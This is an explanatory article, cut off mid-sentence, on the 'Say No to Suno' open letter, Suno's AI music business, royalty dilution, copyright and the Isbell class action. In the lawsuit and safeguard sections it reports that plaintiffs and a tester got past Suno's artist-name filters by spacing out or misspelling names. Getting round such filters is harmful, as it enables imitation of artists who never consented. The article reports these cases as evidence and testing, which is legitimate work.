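# The Say No to Suno campaign and the dispute over AI music and artists' royalties

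## The open letter, its authors and the company it targets

Say No to Suno is an open letter that seven artists and artists' representatives published on 23 February 2026. In it, they urge musicians to reject Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose software turns a typed description into a finished song. They accuse Suno of building its product on music it took without permission, and of supplying streaming services with AI-generated tracks that reduce human artists' royalties. Suno's executives describe the product as a way for people who have never learned an instrument to make music.

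The letter appeared on two blogs about musicians' rights, Music Technology Policy and The Trichordist. The Trichordist's copy, *Say No to Suno* (2026), is dated Monday 23 February. For Music Technology Policy, Music Business Worldwide's *Artist representatives launch ‘Say No To Suno’ campaign* gives the same date, while Complete Music Update's *Suno is a feral pig rampaging through a well tended garden* gives the day before. Also on that Monday, Suno named Jeremy Sirota as its Chief Commercial Officer. Sirota used to run Merlin, which negotiates licences for independent labels.

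The signatories make a simple and rather general appeal to musicians. They write that Suno "is not a platform artists should trust" and end with the slogan that gives the letter its title. The letter contains no conditions for Suno, no rules for a boycott and no invitation to add signatures. The signatories approve of musicians who use what they call responsible AI, meaning services that respect and pay artists, and do not ask anyone to give up AI. They also call for better legal and technical safeguards.

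Much of the letter is a reply to Paul Sinclair, Suno's Chief Music Officer and a former Warner executive. On 2 February he had posted a long memo on LinkedIn titled "Open Studios, not walled gardens". In this dispute, a walled garden is an AI music service that does not let its users download what they make or release it elsewhere. Universal Music Group had insisted on that arrangement when it settled with Udio, Suno's main rival, in October 2025. Sinclair argued against walled gardens, and the signatories defended them.

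### Who signed, and who ran the campaign

Seven people put their names to the letter:

- Ron Gubitz, executive director of the Music Artist Coalition, a US advocacy group for recording artists
- Helienne Lindvall, songwriter and president of the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance, a federation of composers' and songwriters' associations
- David C. Lowery, musician and editor of The Trichordist
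- Tift Merritt, singer-songwriter, practitioner in residence at Duke University and board member of the Artist Rights Alliance, a US musicians' group
- Blake Morgan, artist, producer and president of ECR Music Group, an independent label
- Abby North, president of North Music Group, which administers music rights
- Chris Castle of the Artist Rights Institute, the music lawyer who writes Music Technology Policy

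Complete Music Update reported that the Music Artist Coalition and the European alliance had signed the letter. However, the letter lists only individuals and their titles, including Gubitz and Lindvall, who work for those organisations, so it doesn't show that either organisation adopted the text. No major label is among the signatories, who are mostly songwriters, performers and small rights holders. In an interview for WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026), Merritt expressed concern that labels would strike deals with AI companies and leave independent artists out. That article gives Merritt's title as co-chair of the Artist Rights Alliance, while the letter gives it as board member. Merritt had just helped to organise "Stealing Isn't Innovation", a campaign in which Cyndi Lauper, Bonnie Raitt and other artists pressed AI companies to license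 the music they use.

MusicRadar's widely read report *The hijacking of the world's entire treasure-trove of music* attributes the campaign to a different author, a pressure group called Artists For An Ethical and Sustainable Internet. That name is the subtitle of the blog The Trichordist and appears in its header, directly under the blog's name. Punknews' *David Lowery (Camper Van Beethoven) posts extensive piece on digital music* (2012) gives an earlier version of the subtitle, "Artists For An Ethical Internet". There is no sign of a separate organisation with that name, and it does not appear among the letter's signatures. MusicRadar's writer most likely mistook the subtitle for the name of the letter's author. The article also says Sinclair called copyright law a walled garden, but Sinclair was complaining about closed AI services.

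In February, the campaign consisted of seven people and two blogs, each written or edited by one of the seven. The seven also knew one another's work, and Castle was writing guest posts for Lowery's blog by 2019.

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of arts and music organisations, later took up the letter's slogan. On 3 June 2026 it hired a plane to tow a "SAY NO TO SUNO" banner over an investors' conference in Santa Monica, California, and sent out a mobile billboard. The Trichordist's *As Suno Celebrated a $5.4 Billion Valuation, Artists Took Their Message* (2026) described the protest and reprinted the February letter below the description, with the same seven names. It does not say that the coalition wrote the letter.

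### What Suno does

Mikey Shulman, now chief executive, co-founded Suno in 2022. The user types a one-sentence request, clicks a button and seconds later has a complete recording, with instruments and, if wanted, a singing voice. Suno's help page *Make a song in Simple Mode* gives the example "A synth pop song about having fun all night". Each click produces two versions, according to a guide from Learn Prompting, so the user can keep the better one. People who want more control can write their own lyrics, specify the style more closely or upload audio for the model to work from.

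Journalists who visited Suno's office in January 2026 watched Shulman and a research scientist make a rhythm track without playing an instrument. The two typed a few descriptive words (Afrobeat, flute, drums, 90 beats per minute), got a track back, decided the percussion needed work and kept adjusting it with editing tools.

The amount of human work in a Suno song varies widely. A musician who commented under the letter on The Trichordist had uploaded rough acoustic demos of ten punk songs, asked for 1990s pop punk with big drums, and put the resulting album on SoundCloud. By the commenter's account, these ten tracks are fully AI-generated, meaning that their sound comes entirely from a model, although a person wrote the songs. The same musician later uploaded a country-flavoured demo, liked Suno's arrangement, and used parts of it in a new recording of the song. That recording is a musician's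 work made partly with AI. The distinction matters for every count of "AI music", because a streaming service that labels fully AI-generated tracks is classifying how the recording was made, not who wrote the song.

Some Suno users release their songs commercially. Christopher Townsend, a rapper in Mississippi, began using Suno in October 2025 and within days invented a gospel singer, Solomon Ray. Townsend uses ChatGPT for the lyrics, Suno for the songs, and other AI tools for the cover art and videos. Solomon Ray has reached the Billboard charts.

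On 9 September 2026, after the letter appeared, Suno released v6, a new generation of models developed with Warner, the music company BMG and the French distributor Believe. According to *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026), users can now start from images and video as well as text and audio, and can alter part of a song by describing the change in plain words, such as asking for a gospel choir in the chorus. The three models are a flagship and a less predictable variant, both for paying subscribers, and a lighter version open to everyone. As it rolls these out, Suno is retiring its older models, including those in use when the letter appeared.

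### How large the company is

Two days after the letter, Shulman wrote on LinkedIn that Suno had 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue, and that more than 100 million people had used it in the two years since its launch. Annual recurring revenue projects current subscription payments over twelve months, so the figure does not mean that Suno had already collected $300 million. Even so, the growth was quick. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno* compares the figure with the $200 million in annual revenue that The Wall Street Journal had reported the previous November.

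Subscriptions bring in most of that money. In February, the Pro plan cost $10 a month and the Premier plan $30, with discounts for annual payment. Dividing $300 million by 2 million subscribers gives $150 a year each, or $12.50 a month, which is consistent with most of them being on the cheaper plan. Suno therefore makes most of its money from people who create songs, and their subscription fees don't depend on how often those songs are streamed.

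The plans also determine who may sell the songs. According to Suno's price list, in spring 2026 the free plan allowed ten songs a day and no commercial use, while Pro subscribers could make up to 500 songs a month and received commercial rights to them. Two million subscribers is about one in fifty of the people who had ever tried the service, so most users to date have probably never had a plan that permitted them to release a song for money, though they may have released songs anyway.

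Investors put $250 million into Suno in November 2025 at a valuation of $2.45 billion. On 3 June 2026, the day of the banner over Santa Monica, Suno announced that it had raised more than $400 million at $5.4 billion in a round led by Bond Capital (Shulman, 2026, *The Next Chapter for Suno*; Reuters, 2026, *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation*). The growth of the business between the two rounds is harder to establish. In mid-July, *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music* (Lazarus, 2026) still gave subscriber and revenue figures from February. The article also reported a claim by Amy Wu Martin, who led Menlo Ventures' investment, that Suno had grown fourfold since Menlo invested the previous autumn, but it did not make clear what had quadrupled.

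### The lawsuits on the day of the letter

On 24 June 2024, according to Brooklyn Law School's *Music Copyright in the Gen AI Age*, the three major labels (Universal, Sony Music Entertainment and Warner Music Group) sued Suno for copyright infringement, alongside a similar suit against Udio. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025 and granted it a licence on looser terms than it had given Udio. Universal and Sony were still suing on 23 February 2026. Suno also faced cases from Koda in Denmark and GEMA in Germany, which collect royalties for songwriters.

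### From a finished song to a royalty payment

The signatories' complaint about money depends on what happens to a song after Suno has made it. A song that stays on Suno earns nothing from Spotify and doesn't reduce what anyone else earns there. To put it on a streaming service, the user first has to download it. The user then usually goes through a distributor, a company that delivers recordings from artists and labels to streaming services, because the big services generally don't accept music directly from individuals. The user sends the distributor the audio file, a title, the credits and a cover image, and pays a yearly fee or a percentage of the earnings. The distributor sends the song to Spotify, Apple Music, Deezer and many other services at once. Months later, it collects the song's earnings and forwards them to the user.

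A Suno track can be generated, downloaded, uploaded and streamed, but it can stop after any of the first three stages. The signatories' figure of 7 million tracks a day is the number that users generate. A track earns royalties only at the last stage, when a person or a piece of software plays it on a service that pays for plays.

Streaming services do not pay a fixed price per play, though people often talk as if they did. A service sets aside part of its revenue for rights holders, and this part is the royalty pool. The usual way to share it out is pro rata payment, in which each recording's share of the money equals its share of all the streams that the service counts:

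payment = pool × own streams ÷ all counted streams

If the pool for one month is $1,000,000 and listeners play 200 million counted streams, a singer whose recording has 400,000 of them holds 0.2% of the total and earns $2,000. Suppose a famous band releases an album the next month, adding 50 million streams to the 200 million that listeners would have played anyway. The singer still has 400,000 streams, but they are now 0.16% of the total. Because the pool is still $1,000,000, the singer's payment drops to $1,600.

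Royalty dilution is this fall in existing artists' share of the pool when other tracks add streams to the total. The example doesn't need AI music, because the formula treats all streams alike. The outcome also depends heavily on the assumptions. If the album had attracted enough new subscribers to raise the pool to $1,250,000, the singer's share would still have fallen to 0.16%, but the payment would have stayed at $2,000. If fans had played the band instead of other music, the total would have remained at 200 million streams, and only the artists whose songs they skipped would have earned less.

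Actual royalty accounting is more complicated than this. Services typically run separate pools for different countries and subscription types, and they pay the rights holder, often a label, which then pays the artist according to their contract. Only counted streams affect the shares. Deezer, for example, removes streams it judges fraudulent before dividing the money, so those streams don't dilute anyone's share. Unplayed tracks don't either, however many arrive in a day, because they add no streams.

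## The signatories' case against Suno

The letter opens with the Louvre robbery of late 2025, in which thieves dressed as construction workers took crown jewels worth more than $100 million. Nobody has recovered the jewels, and many people fear they have already been recut and reset. The signatories write that Suno does much the same to music by remixing other people's work and selling it as something new. The comparison combines complaints that rest on different evidence. Some are about how Suno got its training music, and others are about what happens to the songs afterwards, which would matter even if Suno had paid for every recording it used.

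### Consent

The signatories' basic charge, in the text that The Trichordist published, is that Suno scraped "the world's cultural output without permission". Suno has conceded most of the facts, describing its training data as "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, a phrase that Isbell, Lowery and colleagues (2026) quote in the *Class Action Complaint* they later filed against the company. In an investor presentation that Billboard obtained, Suno listed spending of $32 million on computing and $2,000 on training data, according to Complete Music Update.

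The signatories' strongest argument is the moral one that musicians should be able to decide whether a company uses their recordings to build a machine that makes more recordings. Merritt told the Associated Press, in a story carried by WBUR, that AI music companies had used musicians' property "without transparency, consent, or payment". That complaint would stand even if a court ruled that the copying was fair use, the US legal defence that permits some copying without permission, because the musicians still wouldn't have agreed to it. Complete Music Update argues that licensing deals signed afterwards may settle the scraping legally without putting it right morally.

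The product has changed since February. Suno now claims it built v6 from scratch using only licensed music, as Houghton reported in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (2026). Even if that is true, the signatories can object that Suno gained its users and valuation with the earlier models. They can also object that a label's agreement is not the same as a musician's, and Lowery has since made a version of that argument in court.

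### Competition, dilution and fraud

The signatories also accuse Suno of "competing against the very works exploited". Musicians have always faced new competitors, so the complaint depends on consent, because Suno could not exist without the musicians' own recordings. If Suno licensed all its training music, it would compete just as strongly, but musicians would have only the ordinary grievance of any trade against a cheaper rival. The competition also extends beyond streaming, since an advertiser who uses a Suno track instead of commissioning one takes work from a musician even if nobody uploads the track to Spotify.

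The signatories also make the narrower claim that AI tracks dilute royalties by flooding the streaming services, taking money from the musicians whose work made the tracks possible. As evidence of scale, they cite the 7 million tracks generated on Suno each day, which they think suggests that Suno dominates AI music. But these are generated tracks, not streams, so the figure alone can't establish dilution. Complete Music Update adds that the major labels may be able to negotiate protection from dilution in their streaming contracts, in which case the loss would fall mostly on independent artists and small labels. Most of the signatories come from that part of the business.

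The signatories are more cautious about fraud. They cite Deezer, which judges 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks on its service to be fraudulent, and JP Morgan analysts, who expect Deezer's data to reflect the broader market. The argument in its strongest form is that someone who plays tracks with bots needs many different tracks, because millions of plays on a single unknown song would attract attention, and Suno makes them cheap to produce. But Deezer's figure covers the output of several generators, and the letter contains no separate figure for Suno. The signatories write that Suno "has yet to demonstrate persuasively" that it does not supply fraudsters, which puts the burden of proof on the company.

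These economic claims are independent of the claim about consent. Licensing the training music would not reduce dilution or fraud, because a track from a licensed model takes the same share of the royalty pool per stream and is just as useful to a fraudster. Keeping every generated song on Suno's platform would largely prevent both, but the company would still have taken the music without asking.

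### Closed systems after Napster

That second remedy is the walled garden, which the signatories defend by pointing to what happened after Napster. The file-sharing service, launched in 1999, let people swap songs for free until a court order forced it to shut down in 2001. The signatories credit the music industry's eventual recovery to closed systems. Streaming services control access to music, so they can charge listeners and pay rights holders, although the signatories concede that many creators still earn too little. This policy argument doesn't depend on whether Suno's training was lawful.

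The history supports part of this argument. Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell for most of the fifteen years after Napster appeared and began to grow again in 2015, as more people subscribed to streaming services. However, these services only stop listeners from taking the files elsewhere, and suppliers, including Suno's users, can still release music on them through a distributor. Universal's arrangement with Udio instead restricts what users may do with songs they have made. Spotify's success is therefore good evidence that controlled access can get musicians paid, but much weaker evidence that users of a music generator should not be able to release their songs.

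### Are sampling and synthesisers different?

The signatories consider AI fundamentally different from earlier upheavals in the music business. They say the phonograph, cassettes, CDs, MP3s, downloads and streaming all reproduced or distributed creative work, whereas Suno "appropriates and plunders" it. Their list omits synthesisers and samplers, which are a closer comparison because musicians use them to make recordings rather than to copy or deliver finished ones.

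Synthesisers don't fit the signatories' contrast between distributing existing music and appropriating it. They produce sound electronically, and their makers don't have to copy anyone's recordings. They can still replace musicians, and in 1982 the Central London branch of the UK's Musicians' Union called for a ban on synthesisers and drum machines because its members feared for their jobs.

Suno isn't the first music technology that people have used to build on others' recordings without consent, so the signatories' contrast between Suno and earlier tools doesn't hold as they state it. A producer can use a sampler to lift part of an existing recording and build a new track around it, and in the 1980s many hip-hop producers did this without asking. Labels became much more careful about getting permission after 1991, when a federal judge in New York blocked sales of a Biz Markie album that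 contained an unlicensed sample of Gilbert O'Sullivan's "Alone Again (Naturally)". But the history of sampling also helps the signatories, because it led to a licensing system, which is roughly what they want from AI companies.

The law distinguishes between sampling a recording and imitating it, which favours Suno. In a case brought by the musician Anthony Justice and the label 5th Wheel Records, Suno (2025) asked the court to dismiss the claim that it had violated their right to make derivative works from their sound recordings. Under US law, that right covers only new recordings that use the original's actual sounds. A band that imitates a record doesn't infringe it, however close the imitation. Suno thus resembles a sampler during training, when the company copies whole recordings, and a synthesiser when a user generates a song. The signatories would have a stronger case if they made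 the narrower argument that no earlier instrument needed copies of a large part of the world's recorded music before it could work, and that none produced finished songs on request.

### Who owns a Suno song

In an argument aimed at Suno's users, the signatories write that AI output is largely ineligible for copyright in most countries, so "the economic value of the Suno creation lies solely with Suno".

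In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not make a user the author of the output. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the system determines how to express them. Entering prompts repeatedly until something good appears doesn't change this. The Office does recognise copyright in a person's own work where it is still perceptible in the output, and in creative selection, arrangement or editing of generated material, but it judges each case separately.

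US law treats a song, meaning its melody and words, and a recording of that song as two separate works, so a Suno user may own only one of them. Someone who types a sentence and accepts the result probably owns neither. The musician who uploaded acoustic demos of ten punk songs wrote those songs and should keep the copyright in them, but has a weak claim to the recordings Suno produced. Townsend, who uses ChatGPT for Solomon Ray's lyrics and Suno for the music, would have to base a copyright claim mainly on any choices and edits made afterwards.

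The courts have settled only the case where no human is named as the author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image and named his AI system as its sole author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him because the Copyright Act requires a human author, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The appeals court did not decide how much a person using AI has to contribute to qualify as the author. The law abroad is also less uniform than the signatories suggest. The UK's copyright act of 1988 gave rights in computer-generated works to whoever made the arrangements for creating them, and in 2023 a Beijing court recognised a user's copyright in an AI-generated image.

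Suno grants its paying subscribers commercial rights by contract, but a contract can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. A subscriber with a hit might therefore be unable to stop other people from copying the recording, and Suno couldn't rely on copyright to stop them either. The user can still earn money from the unprotected track because the pro rata formula counts streams regardless of who owns the recording, so the value doesn't lie solely with Suno. The signatories' claim about dilution depends on such tracks earning royalties.

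### The conditions for responsible AI

The signatories call it "wonderful" that many musicians are embracing responsible AI to create music and let fans interact with it. They say a responsible AI service should respect and pay artists, enhance human creativity rather than supplant it, and help fans engage with music they love. It must also keep out fraudsters and prevent the mass distribution of "slop" (low-quality AI output). Jonathan Wyner, a Berklee College of Music professor who defends AI as another tool for musicians in the story WBUR carried, could accept most of these conditions.

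The signatories don't say how much a service should pay or whether each artist must opt in, and they name no service that meets their conditions. Universal's arrangement with Udio appears to meet the condition on distribution. Warner's deal with Suno does not, because paying users can still download songs, within monthly limits, and put them on streaming services. Complete Music Update pointed out that the signatories never mention the Warner deal.

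### The protest in Santa Monica

According to The Trichordist, which Lowery edits, the Human Artistry Campaign flew its "SAY NO TO SUNO" banner on 3 June 2026 for the audience of the UBS AI in Entertainment Summit at Shutters on the Beach, a Santa Monica hotel. However, captions on the same page place the plane and the mobile billboard at "Suno's annual meeting". The blog presented the protest as part of a wider backlash against AI companies that also includes local opposition to data centres and power lines.

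The coalition's interests are mixed. Its members include the Recording Industry Association of America, the US record labels' trade body. Isbell, Lowery and colleagues note that Warner and BMG both belong to that association. Both companies now have licensing deals with Suno.

### The lawsuit over musicians' identities

On 31 August 2026 Lowery, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle filed a proposed class action against Suno in federal court in Boston, seeking to represent other musicians in the same position. The complaint has 17 counts, none of them for copyright infringement, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*. Lowery had previously sought a class action against Spotify, in 2015, over unpaid songwriting royalties. Musicians led by David Woulard had already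 brought similar identity claims against Suno in Illinois in October 2025, alongside copyright claims.

The main legal basis is the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's name and identity. It belongs to the performer even when a label owns the recordings. Isbell, Lowery and colleagues argue that Suno made musicians' names a working part of its product. To demonstrate this, they entered only a name and received a song, a written description and a cover image. "Jason Isbell" produced an Americana song called "Paper Bell". "Camper Van Beethoven", the name of one of Lowery's bands, produced quirky late-1980s alternative rock with touches of accordion and fiddle. Suno has filters for artists' names, but the plaintiffs got around them by putting spaces between the letters. Michael Jackson's name, spaced this way, produced two songs called "Glovebox Moonwalk",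 with a white glove in the picture and the lyrics.

The plaintiffs argue that a musician's name leads to that musician's own work on an ordinary music service, but on Suno it leads to an imitation that Suno makes money from. They claim no ownership of any genre, and they don't need to show that Suno's output copies a particular recording. They rely on a 1992 case in which a federal appeals court let the game-show presenter Vanna White pursue Samsung over an advertisement. The advertisement showed a robot in a wig and dress beside a board like the one on "Wheel of Fortune", and the court let her claim proceed although nobody could have mistaken the robot for White.

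Other counts are based on an Illinois law that requires written consent before a company collects someone's voiceprint. The plaintiffs allege that Suno measured and stored features of singers' voices, such as pitch contours and breath dynamics. They want damages, Suno's profits from the alleged conduct, and a court order barring Suno from using musicians' voices and names without consent.

The case also bears on Suno's licences. Warner's artists can choose whether Suno's users may use their names and voices, and BMG has promised its artists that they can choose whether to take part. The plaintiffs treat these terms as recognition that a label's licence for a recording doesn't cover the performer's identity. The February letter contains no argument about names or voices. If the plaintiffs' argument succeeds, Suno will need to do more than license its training data.

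Some of the demonstrations are stronger evidence than others. For "The Chicks", Suno returned country-pop with a prominent fiddle. A simple genre label would produce the same result, so it is poor evidence that Suno holds a profile of the band. The glove and the moonwalk are harder to explain by genre, but they might come from written material about Jackson rather than from analysis of his voice. That would still help the plaintiffs' publicity claims, but not their voiceprint claims.

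A Suno spokesperson first responded with a general statement that the platform's purpose was to help people make original music, "not to trade on anyone's name", according to Houghton's *Suno steals Artist Identities, Jason Isbell wants to stop it* (2026). On 3 November the company asked the court to dismiss the case, as Klein reported in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (2026). Its lawyers compared a prompt to a studio producer's request for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", and argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers using a name to describe a style. They also argued that federal copyright law overrides the state claims, because Congress chose not to protect artistic style and the states should not do so by other means.

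Suno's lawyers also said that the software replaces an artist's name with descriptive tags, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". Screenshots in the complaint also show Suno replacing "taylor swift" with pop and country labels. The plaintiffs answer that the system must recognise the artist to choose the labels, and that names typed with extra spaces get through anyway.

Suno had also objected that the four plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they didn't live, or on behalf of dead artists. On 24 November the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that added 16 more, including The Chicks, the techno producer Carl Craig and the estates of Willie Colón and Sam Moore. According to Houghton's November report, they allege that v6 still responds to artists' names, and that a prompt for Colón produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics. Costa (2026),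 in *The Chicks Join Jason Isbell's Class Action Against Suno*, points out that these allegations target the product Suno sells now, and are harder to prove than a claim about how it trained its models.

Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion the next day, in light of the new filing. The decision was probably procedural, because the plaintiffs had just replaced the complaint that Suno's motion addressed. Houghton presents the decision as keeping the case alive, but Suno can raise the same objections against the new complaint. At the end of November, Kelley had not ruled on whether a musician's right of publicity extends to a name typed into a music generator.

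## Suno's case

Paul Sinclair, a former general manager of Atlantic Records, joined Suno in 2025 to lead its dealings with artists and the industry, according to Suno's *Welcome Paul*. He made part of the company's case in "Open Studios, not walled gardens", a post published three weeks before the letter, just after Grammy week.

### Open studios and walled gardens

Sinclair objected to what he called a "growing narrative" that music would be safest if AI tools stayed inside closed services. If companies had locked music into closed systems over the past 25 years, he wrote, there would be no streaming as people know it, no platforms where billions of people legally use music in what they post, and no bedroom producers with hits on the Hot 100. He wanted AI music to feel like "an open studio", in which companies respect rights and pay creators but also trust users with creative freedom.

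Sinclair's post was directed at Universal, as Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over ‘walled gardens’* explained. After settling with Universal, Udio turned off downloads and gave users 48 hours to retrieve their old tracks. Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, had defended this approach on a Billboard podcast the week before the post. He was happy for fans to play with an artist's music inside a service, but thought that releasing the results on Spotify would use the artist's own work and name to compete with the artist. He also hinted that this was the main reason Universal had no deal with Suno.

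Sinclair had presented Suno as a source of "empowerment". The signatories replied that Suno was empowering only itself, and that gardens have walls to keep out animals "seeking a free lunch".

Sinclair's bedroom producers depended on being able to release their music on streaming services, so he is right that this kind of openness has been good for music. But his examples don't address Nash's objection, which was to the release of music that a machine had derived from other artists' recordings.

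MusicRadar reported at the time that Suno had not responded to the letter, and the company does not seem to have answered it directly since.

### The four principles

The nearest thing to a reply came on 6 August 2026, when Shulman published *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* (2026). He set out four principles, which he said had guided Suno from the beginning:

- **Great music is made by people.** Technology can't replace the experiences, emotions and imperfections that give music meaning. Suno holds weekly writing camps where artists show it how they work and where its tools fall short.
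- **Technology opens new possibilities for creatives.** Suno should help artists make music, reach fans and build careers, and it funds training and grants for this purpose.
- **AI should enable originality, not imitation.** Users should make something new instead of copying existing artists.
- **More people creating music should strengthen the ecosystem.** People who make songs will care more about music and feel closer to the artists who inspire them.

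The first principle differs from what Shulman said on a podcast in 2025, when he suggested that most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend making music. The remark angered many musicians. He later told the Associated Press, in the story WBUR carried, that he wished he had used different words. He said he had meant that perfecting a piece takes a lot of repetition, some of it tedious, and that he plays music for fun every day.

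None of the four principles covers whether Suno should need musicians' consent to train a model on their recordings, which is the signatories' basic complaint. In court, Suno argues that this training is fair use. In the same Associated Press story, Shulman said that technology often develops faster than the law, and that Suno tries to avoid breaking the law while delivering products people want.

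### Songs that stay private

Shulman writes that most of the music people make on Suno is personal, such as "a lullaby for a child", and may never be released. This is his best answer to the signatories' figure of 7 million tracks a day, because unreleased tracks take nothing from the royalty pool.

He gives no numbers for it in the August post. In *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, an undated interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he said that 90% of Suno's users make something on any given day, and that they mostly don't plan to take it anywhere else. He compared them to people who enjoy cooking even though a restaurant would serve them a better meal. He said he had made two songs with his five-year-old the day before and didn't mind if people called them slop, since almost nobody else would ever want to hear them. Infobae's *Tengo una visión del futuro* (2026) quotes him as saying,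 more broadly, that Suno exists so that people can enjoy feeling creative.

The 90% figure measures how many users create songs, not what they do with them. Suno could provide better evidence fairly easily, since it should know how many tracks its users download and whether a small group of them accounts for most of the downloads. It would need streaming services' help to find out how many of those tracks end up on their platforms, perhaps using the watermarks it has promised.

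Tim Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide, doubts that the typical paying user is writing lullabies. In *An open letter to Suno's Mikey Shulman*, he infers from the average of $150 a year per subscriber that a "hefty chunk" of them pay for Premier, which allows 2,000 songs a month. He suspects they want that many songs to collect streaming royalties.

The arithmetic supports only a weak version of this. At the full monthly prices of $10 and $30, one subscriber in eight on Premier, or 250,000 people, would produce that average, although annual discounts would allow for a larger share. If they all used their full allowance, they would make more than 16 million tracks a day, over twice Suno's total, so most of them must be making far fewer. Subscribers who make many tracks also may not release many, since someone who wants one good song may throw away dozens.

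Ingham's stronger evidence is a YouTube video and a Reddit forum that explain how to earn money by putting Suno songs on streaming services. They show that people do this, but not how many.

Even if Shulman is right about most songs, the complaint about dilution could still be valid. If users released just one track in a hundred, that would be 70,000 a day.

### Would more music-making help musicians?

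Shulman supports his fourth principle, a prediction about the whole music business, mainly with an analogy. He told Sequoia Capital that when people began making music on laptops, some feared that teenagers' bedroom beats would flood the platforms. The result, he said, was more bad music, but also more great music, new styles and new stars. He sees no reason why AI should turn out differently. He also rejects the idea of separate AI and non-AI worlds of music, because he expects most recordings to contain some AI.

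Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026) reports that Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, expects the Suno deal to begin a new and growing stream of income for artists and songwriters. Kyncl negotiated the deal, so he is not a neutral forecaster. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* reports that Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company's agreements share revenue with rights holders, but he would not disclose the terms.

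The laptop analogy is a reasonable argument that listeners and newcomers will benefit, but it gives little reason to expect existing musicians to earn more. Newcomers' streams lower those musicians' payments unless the royalty pool grows just as fast, so the music business as a whole could grow while many of the people now working in it lose income.

People might also listen to their own Suno songs instead of other people's records. C.C. Gong, a principal at the Suno investor Menlo Ventures, wrote on LinkedIn that she had moved most of her listening to Suno because she was tired of Spotify's recommendations. Ingham seized on the post, which later disappeared. If listeners like her keep paying for Spotify, the royalty pool stays the same size and only the artists they used to play lose out, but if they cancel, the pool shrinks for everyone. Shulman says he isn't trying to build an AI version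 of Spotify. Gong's post shows that a song can compete with musicians without leaving Suno, though one investor's habits are not much evidence about 100 million users.

A good test would track what people spend on subscriptions, concerts and records before and after they start using Suno, and compare them with similar people who don't use it. Shulman has not offered such a comparison, though Suno may already have some of the data. *Suno Offers Cash As Formidable Lawyer Joins Artists' Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Suno recently bought the concert-listing service Songkick from Warner, and that the purchase gave it access to millions of fans' concert profiles and listening habits.

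### Safeguards against imitation

Brody set out Suno's more specific defence on imitation in a LinkedIn post on 11 June 2026. Wieduwilt (2026), in *Suno's product chief details its AI safeguards*, quotes his central claim: "We do not use artist names as a category of training metadata." Metadata means the text attached to each recording during training. A music model learns to connect this text with sound, so if recordings are labelled with a singer's name, typing that name later may produce something like the singer's voice. Suno says it left the names out for this reason, as part of the training methods it calls "Original Creation, By Design".

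Outsiders can't easily check Brody's claim. In its *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, a summary of training data required by California law, Suno describes over 100 million audio files with text about genres and types of music. That fits the claim, but the document doesn't mention artists' names. RouteNote, citing 404 Media's report on leaked source code, says Suno appears to have collected music and metadata from services including Deezer and Genius. Those services list music by artist, so Suno probably had the names and would have had to remove them before training. An independent inspection of the training data could settle the question.

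Even if Brody is right, leaving out a singer's name doesn't remove the singer's voice from the recording. A model can still learn which kind of voice tends to go with a certain genre, period and production style. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and critic of unlicensed AI training, tested an early version of Suno and found that some prompts that named no artist produced vocals resembling a famous singer's. Music Business Worldwide published the results in *Suno is a music AI company aiming to generate $120 billion*. Suno has since replaced the models he tested.

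The second safeguard is the filter that replaces artists' names in prompts with descriptive tags. Newton-Rex got around an early version by slightly misspelling names. Brody says v6 still blocks direct requests for songs in the likeness of a known artist. However, even a filter that worked perfectly would turn a request for one band into a request for that band's style.

Suno also screens what users upload. In October 2024, it announced that it would check uploaded audio with technology from Audible Magic, which identifies existing recordings (Suno, 2024). It now also screens with ACRCloud and checks lyrics with Musixmatch, and it was the first platform to adopt Musixmatch's Sentinel system, according to Interspace Music. These checks can stop someone from uploading a hit and asking for a new version. They are probably less useful to unsigned musicians whose recordings are missing from the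 databases, and they do not apply to the recordings Suno gathered for training.

Brody argues that these measures together provide more copyright protection than traditional music software ever had. That may well be true, since ordinary recording software doesn't check whether its users own the sounds they import. But it also doesn't produce a finished song in an established style on request, so it needs fewer safeguards.

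In June, the singer SZA said that AI models had been trained on hundreds of her songs. A Suno spokesperson declined to comment and pointed to Brody's post, according to *Suno Launches ‘Spark,’ New Incubator Program for Independent Artists*. A promise that the output won't imitate her doesn't address her objection to the use of her music for training.

### Musicians who use Suno

The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie first tried Suno several years ago and wasn't impressed. He came back as it improved and now uses it to turn rough ideas into demos, which he finishes with his producers. He also lets fans remix his songs on Suno by changing the lyrics or the production. Gatie told Axios that AI has its faults, but that artists should help make it good for music instead of "sitting on the sidelines complaining". He thinks fan remixes could greatly benefit artists if someone finds a way to make money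 from them.

Christopher Townsend, who releases gospel songs as Solomon Ray, relies on Suno for much more of the finished recording. But he told the Associated Press that he understood why other artists would be afraid, since Solomon Ray has an immaculate voice, never gets sick and works faster than Townsend can. Shulman's favourite example is a poet who, under the stage name Xania Monet, used Suno to set a decade of her poems to music and found a new audience.

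These musicians' uses of Suno affect other people's work differently. Gatie's demos may save him studio time, but he still employs his producers, while Solomon Ray's songs need no singer or band. Nobody knows how common either practice is among professionals. According to MusicRadar's *We're the Ozempic of the music industry*, Shulman 
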